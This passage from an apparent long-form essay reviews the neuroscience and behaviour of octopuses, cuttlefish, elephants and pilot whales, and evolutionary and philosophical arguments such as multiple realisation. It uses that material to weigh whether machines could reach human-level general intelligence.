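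Some scientists therefore describe the octopus as having nine brains, though Tamar Gutnick prefers to speak of "one brain and eight very clever arms". In *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020) tested how independent the arms are. Each octopus put one arm into an opaque, Y-shaped maze, where it could not see the arm or the food. Six octopuses had to learn whether to go left or right, and another six whether the rough or the smooth tube led to food. Five of the six in each group learned their task. According to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, these octopuses could then solve the maze with arms they had never used in it, so the arms had not each learned the task separately.

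An octopus arm's nerve cord is also less strange than talk of "nine brains" suggests. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) compares it to a spinal cord. The paper reports bundles of fibres that run along the arm, some connected mainly to the suckers and others to the arm muscles. Vertebrate spinal cords have similar connections between their segments, and they too can produce reflexes without the brain.

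*Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, a paper on octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and their relatives, describes the central brain as more centralised than the nervous system of any other invertebrate except insects. Octopuses are therefore poor evidence that an animal can learn without a central brain, though they show that flexible movement does not require a brain that controls every detail.

### The wiring of the vertical lobe

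The vertical lobe, at the top of the central brain, contains about 25 million neurons, roughly half the central brain's total. It helps octopuses learn from what they see and form long-term memories. In the 1960s and 1970s, J. Z. Young and E. G. Gray described its wiring as very simple. About 1.8 million fibres bring in mostly visual information and pass it to 25 million small neurons. These pass it to about 65,000 large neurons, which carry the lobe's output.

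Biologists call this layout "fan-out, fan-in". Insects have a similar layout in the mushroom body, where they form memories of smells, and mammals have one in the cerebellum. Spreading signals over many cells makes it easier to keep similar experiences apart. If two crabs of different colours activate different sets of cells, an octopus can learn to avoid one without also avoiding the other.

Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, examined the wiring in much more detail. They cut a tiny block of one octopus's vertical lobe into 892 slices, each 30 millionths of a millimetre thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. They followed 516 pieces of nerve cells from slice to slice and marked the synapses.

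They found two kinds of small neuron where Young and Gray had described one. About 89% of the cells in the lobe are "simple amacrine" cells, which have a single unbranched fibre. Each receives input from only one of the incoming fibres. Since there are about 22.3 million simple cells and 1.8 million incoming fibres, each fibre supplies about

22.3 million / 1.8 million ≈ 12 simple cells

Another 1.6% are "complex amacrine" cells, which have branches and combine dozens to hundreds of inputs. Bidel and colleagues think these cells inhibit the output neurons. If so, the amacrine cells could subtract the general level of activity and make the response to a particular sight stand out, for example when the light changes.

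Each simple cell in the octopus's memory circuit receives only one input, which it passes on with varying strength. In other known memory circuits, each cell in the middle layer combines several inputs. A cell in a fruit fly's mushroom body, for instance, combines about six. Bidel and colleagues suggest that a bundle of several hundred simple cells, with a few complex ones, does the work that a single more complicated neuron does in other animals. Nobody has yet tested this. If it is right, a brain can make up for simple neurons by having more of them, as engineers do with artificial units.

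Signals in the block also ran almost entirely in one direction, from input to output. Bidel and colleagues found no loops except a few two-way contacts between fibres, which probably regulate the circuit. The mammalian hippocampus, by contrast, has many connections that feed signals back into the same region.

The block came from one animal and made up only about a ten-thousandth of the lobe. Many fibres extended beyond it, so the researchers could not trace most cells completely. But they found the same main connections in a small sample from another part of the lobe, and earlier recordings of electrical activity suggest that these connections work the same way throughout.

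*Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same tissue, divides the complex cells into five types. It also describes what look like immature neurons, so adult octopuses may keep adding cells to the lobe. Some mammals add neurons to the hippocampus as adults, but in octopuses the new cells may be part of the animal's rapid growth.

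The octopus may not have evolved this circuit from nothing. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe use some of the same genes as memory cells in flies, and mentions a proposal that structures like the mushroom body had a common origin. If that origin was in an ancestor that flies and octopuses don't share with us, it doesn't affect the comparison with humans. An older origin would support the possibility that all these lineages inherited a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend.

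### Does octopus memory depend on stronger synapses?

A short burst of intense activity can strengthen a synapse in a mammal's brain for hours or longer. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation (LTP) and think it helps form memories. In *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain*, Hochner, Brown and colleagues found LTP in slices of the octopus's vertical lobe, where the incoming fibres meet the small neurons.

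Finding LTP in a brain slice does not show that the living animal uses it to remember. In *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008) tested this by giving octopuses a mild electric shock whenever they touched a red ball. An octopus passed once it had left the ball alone four times in a row. The next day, the researchers presented the ball again without the shock.

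Before training, the researchers cut the main input to the vertical lobe in 12 octopuses. In 14 others, they stimulated that input electrically to strengthen synapses throughout the lobe. Control octopuses had similar operations without the cut or the stimulation. If long-term potentiation (LTP) stores a memory by strengthening a few selected synapses, strengthening them all in advance should interfere with storing new memories, much as highlighting every line of a book makes it harder to find the important ones.

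The octopuses with the cut needed about ten trials to pass, while their comparison group needed five, and they remembered poorly the next day. The stimulated octopuses learned at least as fast as their comparison group but also remembered poorly. Ten of the 14 stimulated octopuses touched the red ball in each of the first three tests, compared with four of the 15 in their comparison group.

Shomrat and colleagues conclude that octopuses, like mammals, form short-term and long-term memories in different places, and that LTP in the vertical lobe helps form the long-term ones. After the stimulation, most of the animals still attacked a white ball that they had earlier learned to associate with food. This suggests that the stimulation had not simply made them ill or erased their memories, and that their older memories were probably stored outside the lobe. The stimulation also used up only part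 of the lobe's capacity for LTP, which may be why it damaged memory less than the cut did.

Many synapses in the mammalian hippocampus need NMDA receptors for LTP, but those in the octopus vertical lobe do not. There, the receiving cell probably makes nitric oxide, which spreads back to the incoming fibre and makes it release more of its chemical signal. One type of synapse in the mammalian hippocampus also strengthens without NMDA receptors.

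Cuttlefish have a vertical lobe with the same basic layout as the octopus's, but their long-term potentiation (LTP) occurs at a different stage, where signals converge on the output neurons. *The vertical lobe of cephalopods* (Shomrat, Turchetti-Maia and colleagues, 2015) concludes that evolution may have produced complex memory networks several times, with a similar organisation but different molecules. It is therefore unlikely that all intelligent brains need a particular molecule.

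### What octopuses and cuttlefish can learn

Octopuses do less well in controlled tests than their reputation for escaping from tanks and opening jars suggests. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, describes them as rather slow learners in mazes and jar-opening tasks. He notes that one well-known jar experiment worked only if the animals already had experience of opening containers.

Octopuses did better in a puzzle from *Pull or Push?* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016). Seven octopuses learned to open an L-shaped container of food, then to get it through a tight hole in a clear partition. The researchers later turned the container round, made the partition opaque, and finally changed the container's position at random. All seven passed every stage. They slowed at the start of each one but soon adapted, so they had probably not just memorised a fixed series of movements.

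Another common test is reversal learning. An animal learns which of two choices brings food, and then the researchers switch which one is rewarded, often several times. An animal that notices the pattern should adjust faster each time. In *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021) gave octopuses a choice between a left and a right tube.

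Two octopuses that received food for correct choices, but no clear signal for wrong ones, failed to learn even the original task in 40 sessions, making 272 and 346 errors. When the researchers began lowering a black rod into the water after each wrong choice, the same animals learned the task within five and seven sessions. Four others that saw the rod from the start learned quickly. The octopuses generally made fewer errors with each successive reversal of the correct choice, but they never learned to switch after a single error.

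Chimpanzees, rats and cockroaches have reached that point in similar tests, so success does not require a large brain, and an octopus's failure may be due more to the experiment than to the animal's ability. Earlier studies had different problems. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus* that some gave the animals extra training after a switch or may have let the experimenter give them unintended hints.

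Some wild octopuses carry objects for later use. In 2009, Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman reported observing more than 20 veined octopuses in Indonesia, some of which carried coconut shell halves under their bodies. Carrying the shells forced them to walk awkwardly on stiff arms and gave them no protection on the way. When they needed shelter, they put the halves together and hid inside.

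The observations do not show that the octopuses imagined a future need, although the behaviour looks like planning. Natural selection may have produced a habit of carrying shells because octopuses that carried them survived more often. Their ancestors could have carried clam shells before people left coconuts on the seabed. An experiment would have to change the situation, as the tests of planning in crows did, and see whether the octopuses changed what they carried.

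*Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (Fiorito and Scotto, 1992) reports the most disputed experiment. Untrained octopuses watched trained ones choose between two objects that differed only in colour. When tested alone, the observers consistently chose the object they had seen the others choose. They learned faster than the trained octopuses had through reward and punishment, and still chose correctly five days later.

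Boal (1996) describes the controversy that followed in *Science* and notes that such social learning would be surprising in a solitary animal. Seeing another octopus attack an object may have made that object more attractive to the observers, even if they didn't understand that attacking it brings food. This would still be social learning, but a much simpler form than copying a solution to a problem.

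Cuttlefish have shown self-control in a test like the one in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues offered six cuttlefish a piece of prawn immediately or a live shrimp, which they preferred, after a delay. The longest each cuttlefish waited for the shrimp ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They did not wait when the shrimp was visible but never became available. Those that waited longest were the quickest to learn in a separate test. Six animals are too few to establish that link firmly, and patience may be a specialised skill in cuttlefish, which spend much of their time camouflaged and motionless.

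Hoffmann says that octopuses usually live less than five years and that females die once their eggs hatch, so the young grow up without parents to learn from. This counts against the idea that flexible problem solving requires a long childhood or a complex social life. Each octopus also starts with only what it inherited, so its behaviour may not show everything that such a brain could learn in a longer life.

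### Why the elephant's brain size is misleading

Elephants have the largest brains of any land animal. To count the neurons in one, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues divided the right half of an adult male's brain into 381 pieces and doubled the results. The whole brain weighed about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a human brain, so brain weight is no better a guide to intelligence than total neuron count.

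Of the elephant brain's 257 billion neurons, about 251 billion are in the cerebellum. Other mammals have on average about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cerebral cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant needs the extra neurons to control its trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction, and to process sensations from it.

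An elephant's cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but contains only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Its neurons are much larger than those of other mammals and so lie further apart. About 11,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of its cortex, compared with 80,000 in humans. The elephant's cortex is also more folded than ours, so neither its weight nor its folds are a good guide to how many neurons it contains.

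This count comes from a single animal. An earlier estimate, based on neuron density and cortical volume, was 7–8 billion. By either figure, an elephant has at most about half as many cortical neurons as a human.

Some biologists divide a brain's weight by the weight expected for an animal of that size. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give a ratio of 7 or 8 for humans and 1.3 for African elephants, about the same as for a camel or a squirrel. *Aging*, a review of ageing in elephants, gives elephants about 2. The ratio corrects for the elephant's body size, but it ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

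### What elephants have done in experiments

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide. Elephants have somewhat fewer than chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans but more than macaques and baboons, so on this view they should be roughly as capable as apes. A few experiments support this, but they tested very few animals.

In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a very large mirror. They painted a white mark on one side of each elephant's head, where the animal could see it only in the mirror, and an invisible mark on the other side. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible mark with her trunk but not the invisible one, so she was probably not just reacting to the feel of the paint. The other two did not touch the mark.

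One success in three shows that an elephant can use a mirror to examine its own body, but not how common the ability is. The ability also may not require much intelligence, because researchers reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, had passed a version of the test. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* ranks elephants below chimpanzees in both mirror recognition and tool use.

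In 2011, Plotnik and colleagues tested cooperation in 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. Two elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring a table of food within reach. If only one pulled, the rope slipped out and neither could get the food. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for their partner, and they usually did not pull when the partner could not reach the rope. One young elephant stood on her end of the rope and let her partner do all the pulling.

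The elephants had practised with shorter delays, so they may have learned a simple rule, such as pulling only when another elephant was at the other end. The young elephant's trick is harder to explain this way, but only one animal did it.

Also in 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues hung food out of reach of three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. A seven-year-old male named Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it, without visible trial and error beforehand. He later fetched the cube from other places, and when it was missing he used other objects. The other two elephants never solved the problem.

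Kandula also didn't use the sticks the researchers provided. Foerder and colleagues suggest that an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can't use the trunk to smell and feel for the food. When elephants failed earlier tasks that required sticks, researchers concluded that the animals lacked insight, but the tool may have been better suited to an animal with hands.

In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues reported that wild African elephants may address one another with something like names. They analysed 469 low rumbles recorded in Kenya and trained a computer program to predict from the sound which elephant the caller was addressing. The program was right 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% when given meaningless data. The researchers also played recordings to 17 elephants, which approached the loudspeaker more quickly and called back sooner when the original caller had been addressing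 them.

The program's success could not be explained by callers imitating the elephant they were addressing, as dolphins do. But the researchers could not identify which part of a call was the name, and it remains unclear whether different elephants use the same name for the same individual. Even if they do, naming individuals is only a small part of what people do with language.

### The pilot whale's cortex

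The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a more serious problem for the idea that the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that its neocortex contains about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the usual figure for humans.

| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Macaques and baboons | 1–3 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
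| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion |
| Human | about 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 37 billion |

Mortensen's team counted cells in small tissue samples under a microscope and scaled up the results. Herculano-Houzel has questioned the whale figure because she thinks the samples were too small. She and her colleagues accept that this method and their own usually give similar results, so the disagreement is about how Mortensen's team applied its method to the whale. Another count of the same species using her method would help to settle it.

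If the figure is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown, or a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence. Whales are hard to test and have no hands to make tools with, so they could have abilities that researchers can't see from their behaviour in the sea. But nothing researchers have observed suggests that they reason twice as well as people.

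A carrion crow has only about 0.7 billion neurons in its whole pallium, less than a tenth of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex, yet its close relatives match chimpanzees in some tests. Neuron counts may help to explain differences in intelligence between closely related animals, but they are an unreliable guide across distant groups. How the neurons connect, how quickly signals travel between them and what the animal has a chance to learn probably matter too. Engineers therefore cannot expect to reach human-level intelligence just by matching the number of neurons in a human cortex, but this is no reason to think they could not find a suitable arrangement.

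## From clever animals to human-level intelligence

No crow, octopus or elephant has tested a scientific theory, told a story about the past or improved a machine invented by an earlier generation. A sceptic can therefore accept all the evidence about animals and still object that, although several kinds of brain produce some intelligence, only the human brain is known to produce human-level intelligence.

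Evidence from living animals cannot refute this objection. How much it matters depends on what separates people from clever animals. If people mostly have more of the abilities that crows have, plus language and a long history of learning from one another, the animal evidence covers much of what AGI would need. If human thought needs a mechanism that no other animal has, the evidence leaves out the part that matters most for AGI.

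### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not only in degree as Darwin thought. They accept that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, but they think only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think the same ability lets people reason about causes they cannot see, such as physical forces and other people's beliefs.

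Some animals have passed a test that seems to require this ability. An animal that sees the pair AA must choose BB instead of CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH instead of JJ. Neither choice shares an item with the original pair, so the animal has to match "same" with "same" and "different" with "different". Chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets of pictures.

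Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks. One measure of variety is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the display that each kind of item takes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, sixteen different ones have 4 bits, and two different ones have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find it harder to tell "different" from "same" when there are only two pictures.

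In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues gave this test to two baboons and two people. With 16 pictures in each display, both species learned the task and applied it to new pictures. The researchers then cut the sample to two pictures, which made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but did no better than chance when they were different, as the entropy explanation predicts.

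This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the task, but it doesn't show that the apes that passed with pairs did the same. Penn and colleagues say the test could not demonstrate relational reasoning even in principle, because an animal can always compare amounts of variety instead. If so, it is also a poor test of whether animals lack the ability. Their claim that animals lack it has to rest on the other evidence they review, such as studies of how animals reason about causes and other minds.

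*Darwin's mistake* appeared with replies from other researchers. One reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008; autapomorphies are traits found in a single lineage), argues that the gap between human and animal minds looks so wide because all our close relatives in the human family have died out. It also argues that attributing the whole gap to one trait is premature.

Even if Penn and colleagues are right, their theory gives little support to scepticism about machines. They describe the human ability as an approximation to a "physical symbol system", AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's term for a system, such as an ordinary computer, that builds structured expressions out of symbols and transforms them by rules. They also suggest that computer models which combine symbols with neural networks could help explain how the ability works. If they have identified what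 animals lack, researchers are already trying to build it, though this doesn't imply that the rest of human intelligence would be easy to add.

### What language and culture contribute

People also inherit words, numbers, maps and the discoveries of earlier generations. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, another reply to Penn and colleagues, asks whether such external symbol systems produce the gap between human and animal minds. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy thought that if a child somehow survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, its cognitive skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues quote this view but reject it, because they think the gap is much deeper than language or culture can explain.

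The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that young children build distinctively human ways of thinking through contact with other people. Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2021) quote her view that these ways of thinking "are made of old parts", so genetic evolution needed to make only small adjustments to get them started. The biologist Kevin Laland gives genes a larger role. According to Rose's review of his book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, Laland argues that genes and culture changed together in a runaway process that was the main force behind the evolution of modern humans. For example, better tools would have made it more useful to learn from others, and better learners would then have improved the tools. Rose admires the book but thinks Laland goes too far in extending this account to religion, charity and art.

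If culture explained the whole gap, an ape raised among people should acquire human skills. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, write that even the cleverest animals fail to acquire some of these skills after long training or a human upbringing. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, is more hopeful. He points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, so animals might do better if researchers could give them those experiences. Until someone shows this, the most likely explanation is that a child's brain already differs in some way that lets it absorb a culture.

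Still, human and animal brains differ less than their achievements suggest, because human achievements depend on culture. Nobody alone on a desert island would invent calculus, and humans with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years without writing. A machine would not need to develop its own culture to reach AGI, because engineers can give it whatever people have recorded of theirs. But they would still have to supply whatever enables a child, but not an ape, to use that record.

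### Does evolution tend towards human-like intelligence?

Biologists have debated this mainly when discussing the search for intelligent aliens. In "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans are the product of a long chain of accidents. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote, in a passage quoted on daviddarling.info. He thought it would be foolish to expect anything similar on another planet.

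The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to this argument in a 1995 exchange with the biologist Ernst Mayr, reprinted as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). Sagan said the search was for any creature that could build a radio telescope, not for humanoids. He said such a creature might evolve in many ways, each unlikely but together fairly probable. The same distinction between resembling humans and matching their abilities applies to AGI.

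Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, of which only one founded a civilisation. He concluded that high intelligence is extremely improbable. But this fraction is about species, and the argument is about planets. Suppose each species independently had a one-in-50-billion chance of founding a civilisation. On a planet with 50 billion species, the chance that at least one would do so is

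1 − (1 − 1/50,000,000,000)^50,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

The true chance could be far lower, since people would find exactly one success on their own planet even if nearly all other planets had none. Mayr's figure therefore does not establish whether intelligence is likely or unlikely on a planet with life. Sagan similarly objected that if we can generalise from Earth, we should expect other planets like it to produce a technological species too, and if we can't, Mayr's argument also fails.

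Sagan also claimed that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that fossils show a general trend towards intelligence. Lineweaver (2007) explains in *Paleontological Tests* why the trend may be an illusion. Humans have exceptionally large brains for their size, so anyone who traces our ancestors backwards will find smaller and smaller brains. Tracing an elephant's ancestors backwards would similarly show shorter and shorter noses, but this would not mean that evolution tends towards trunks. In most of the lineages Lineweaver examines, relative brain size stayed about the same after they separated from ours.

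Brain size increased in the lineages of dolphins, birds, and hoofed and carnivorous mammals, but Lineweaver doubts that these cases are fully independent. Animals whose eyes evolved separately shared some 3,500 million years of history and then spent about 500 million years apart, only about an eighth of the total. They had already inherited similar genes, cells and ways of building a body from their shared ancestors. He thinks the same is true of animals with large brains, so we cannot assume that alien life would develop them.

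This objection is stronger against claims about aliens than against claims about machines, because engineers do not have to start from a lifeless planet. It matters to engineers mainly if the inherited nervous system arose by luck, which Shulman considers possible.

In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued instead that evolution would inevitably produce humans or something like them. He based this on many cases of convergence, including sabre-toothed predators that evolved separately among marsupials and placental mammals. The biologist Jerry Coyne objects, in *Does evolutionary convergence prove God?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), that human intelligence is a bad example of convergence because it evolved only once, like feathers or the elephant's trunk. Conway Morris later seemed less optimistic about animals, saying in a talk reported in Air & Space Magazine's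 *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* that they would never match human mental abilities.

The philosopher Russell Powell (2020) takes a position between the two. He partly defends the view that the history of life depends on accidents, but suggests that cognition may be an important exception. He does not extend this exception to cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what earlier generations made. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) cites him for the view that such culture might be rare even on planets with complex brains and social animals. Powell's position fits the animal evidence well, since crows and apes learn and use tools but have not built up a technology.

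The important question for AGI is why high intelligence is rare. Mayr suggested that natural selection may not favour it, since millions of species do well without it, or that it may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Only the second would be an obstacle to engineers, who can aim for intelligence directly. We cannot determine which reason is correct by counting the species without it.

### How quickly humans appeared

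Lineweaver points out that octopuses have had 600 million years since their ancestors separated from ours, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, but neither has built a radio telescope. Mussini replies that octopuses have not been clever for most of that time. Their early relatives had shells and probably much simpler brains. The last common ancestor of living octopuses lived late in the age of dinosaurs, and the most complex octopus brains probably evolved after that, separately in several lineages.

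The same is true of other clever animals. Mussini writes that cumulative culture requires general problem-solving ability, social life, tool use, and behaviour that animals learn from one another. In vertebrates, these mostly appeared within the last 34 million years. An early relative of elephants that lived 35 million years ago had a brain about a fifth as large as expected for a mammal of its size, and the brain of the common ancestor of whales and hippos was less than half the expected size. Dolphins' brains are now four to five times the expected size.

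Humans then evolved quickly. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom think at most one hard step could have occurred in that time. Neanderthals, whose lineage separated from ours more than 430,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours, controlled fire, made tools from several parts and wore ornaments. Mussini doubts that such a quick change could explain why technological species are rare.

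Speed alone is weak evidence, though, because an extremely unlikely event can also happen quickly, just as a lottery win takes only a moment. It is more informative that humans appeared so soon after other clever animals. Suppose that getting from clever animals to humans takes extraordinary luck. On the few planets where it happens, it is about equally likely to happen at any time while the planet remains habitable. If clever animals appeared 100 million years ago and the Earth has another billion years left, the chance that humans would appear in the first 100 million years is

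100/1,100 ≈ 9%

If no such luck is needed, we might well expect humans to appear that early. The timing could therefore favour this view by up to 11 to 1. But if the period began 500 million years ago, when Watson thinks a technological species could already have appeared, the chance is a third and the timing favours this view by only about 3 to 1. Mussini's dates support the later start, because no animal seems to have had the necessary abilities 500 million years ago. The calculation also assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for large animals, which is uncertain.

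### Could humans have kept other species from catching up?

Shulman and Bostrom noted that the first technological species may also prevent others from evolving. Mills and colleagues describe something similar in bacteria, which evolved two ways of using light for energy, one based on chlorophyll and the other on a substance called retinal. The two methods suit different conditions, so both groups survived, but together they may have left no room for either method to evolve again. In the same way, humans may have prevented other species from evolving high intelligence by taking over the way of life that would have rewarded it. Researchers still disagree about whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

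Sagan made this point about civilisations. Only one developed radio, but Europeans had destroyed the Aztec civilisation long before then, and nobody knows what the Aztecs would have invented if left alone.

Lineweaver asks who occupied the supposed niche for intelligence 500 million years ago. Humans couldn't have kept other species out of it before they existed, so this is a good objection if pre-emption has to explain the whole history of life. The objection is weaker if clever animals are as recent as Mussini thinks, because other species then had little time to reach human-level intelligence before us, and our presence may explain why none has reached it since. This removes one reason for thinking the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence was hard, but humans are still the only known example of a species that took it.

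### Would a larger crow brain be enough?

Shulman and Bostrom also urge caution because crow and octopus brains may use methods that work well up to a point and then stop improving, however many neurons evolution adds. Similarly, a chess program can beat every human player, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by making it larger.

Octopuses and dolphins may have fallen short of human-level intelligence for reasons other than a limit in their brains. An octopus dies young without teaching its offspring, and a dolphin has no hands and cannot light a fire under water. But nobody has evidence that their brains would scale up. The only brain known to have reached human-level intelligence is a primate's, and according to Herculano-Houzel it did so largely by growing.

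Shulman and Bostrom also describe how evolution could get stuck. The first kind of nervous system to appear might spread everywhere and leave no room for another that would have led to higher intelligence. Engineers can get stuck too if they put all their effort into one design, but they can more easily abandon it and try another. The risk of a dead end is therefore a reason to doubt any particular method, including one modelled on crows, but not to think that every method will fail.

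### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses many of the same animals to argue against AGI. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that neither people nor machines can have general-purpose minds.

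He is probably right that there is no single ladder, but AGI doesn't require one. Let *hᵢ* be how well a typical person does at task *i*, and *aᵢ* how well a machine does. The machine matches people if

*aᵢ* ≥ *hᵢ* for every task *i*

If a machine were at least as good as a human at every task, we could call it at least as capable overall without adding up scores or deciding which tasks matter most. Similarly, a supermarket that charges less than another for every item is cheaper whatever a shopper buys. A squirrel and a human cannot be compared in this way because each is better than the other at something, but it does not follow that no machine could be at least as good as a human at everything.

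Kelly's stronger argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. Suppose that human-level performance at each of three tasks takes 10 units of some resource. A machine with 30 units can match people at all three, or use everything on one and do far better at it. But AGI only has to match people, who are not the best possible specialists either. A machine with 60 units could match people at all three and have 30 left over. Trade-offs would rule out AGI only if no machine could ever have enough resources to do what one human brain does, and the existence of squirrels gives us no reason to believe that.

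Kelly accepts that AI systems will surpass people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to industrial machines, none of which can beat an average person at every physical task. But that may be only because factories had no use for such a machine. It is also unclear what counts as one entity. Kelly describes the human mind as a society of many kinds of thinking, so he can't deny that an AI system is one entity just because it combines several specialised programs.

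His argument does show that a machine is unlikely to match people equally closely at every task. Shulman and Bostrom expect this too, because software is already far better than people in many fields. By the time a machine reached the human level at its weakest task, it would probably be far above that level at others.

Kelly's view also weakens the argument from animals in one respect. If intelligence is not a single scale with crows below humans, a machine with all of a crow's abilities might be no closer to doing science than a machine with none of them.

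## From living brains to computers

Crows, octopuses and elephants all think with living neurons, in bodies that have to feed and repair themselves. A sceptic can accept that several architectures support intelligence and still deny that a silicon chip could, because comparing living brains doesn't show whether something made of other materials could think.

Philosophers have debated multiple realisation, the thesis that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity, since the 1960s. If the thesis is already true of animals, it is easier to believe that a computer could be another such system.

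### Putnam's octopus

Some philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, just as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam (1967) used the octopus to argue against this view.

Putnam argued that if pain is a brain state, then every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, must share one physical and chemical state, and no creature that cannot feel pain can ever be in that state. The same must hold for every other mental state, so the theory fails if an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry while their brains are in different chemical states. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists.

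He proposed that a state counts as pain or hunger because of what it does. He described an organism by a table that gives, for each internal state and sensory input, the probability of every possible next state and action:

Pr(next state, action | present state, input)

For example, an animal is thirsty if it is in a state that makes it likely to drink when it finds water, and drinking moves it into a state that makes it less likely to drink again. The table does not specify what the animal is made of. Putnam remarked that even a body with a soul could fit such a table.

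Putnam gave no measurements of octopus brains, so his claim about hunger was a conjecture. He acknowledged that it might be wrong, because octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. Evolution might likewise have produced the same brain state for pain in every lineage, though he thought this unlikely.

### How different are the brains?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that Putnam's case looks strong only because he describes minds in broad terms and brains in fine detail. People and octopuses both seek food when hungry, but they seek different foods in different ways. If we describe them in enough detail to distinguish their brain states, we would also distinguish their kinds of hunger, and if we describe them broadly enough to treat their hunger as the same, we might treat their brain activity as the same too.

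They also point out that neuroscientists compare brains across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in 1909, compared 55 species and gave matching areas the same numbers. Later researchers identified 32 visual areas in macaques and expected to find a similar organisation in people. Bechtel and Mundale think such comparisons would not work so well if different brains produced the same abilities in very different ways.

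However, macaques and humans inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that only traits that evolved separately can test the thesis. Two species can inherit the same brain structure even if a different one would work as well, so the similarity does not show that only that structure can do the job.

The point about coarse and fine descriptions is harder to answer, but it matters less for AGI than for the philosophy of mind, because whether a system counts as AGI depends on the tasks it can do, not on its mental states.

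### What would count as a real case

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro complain that both sides rely on a vague idea of "same but different". Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, set four conditions for two things to be multiple realisations of one kind:

1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
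4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

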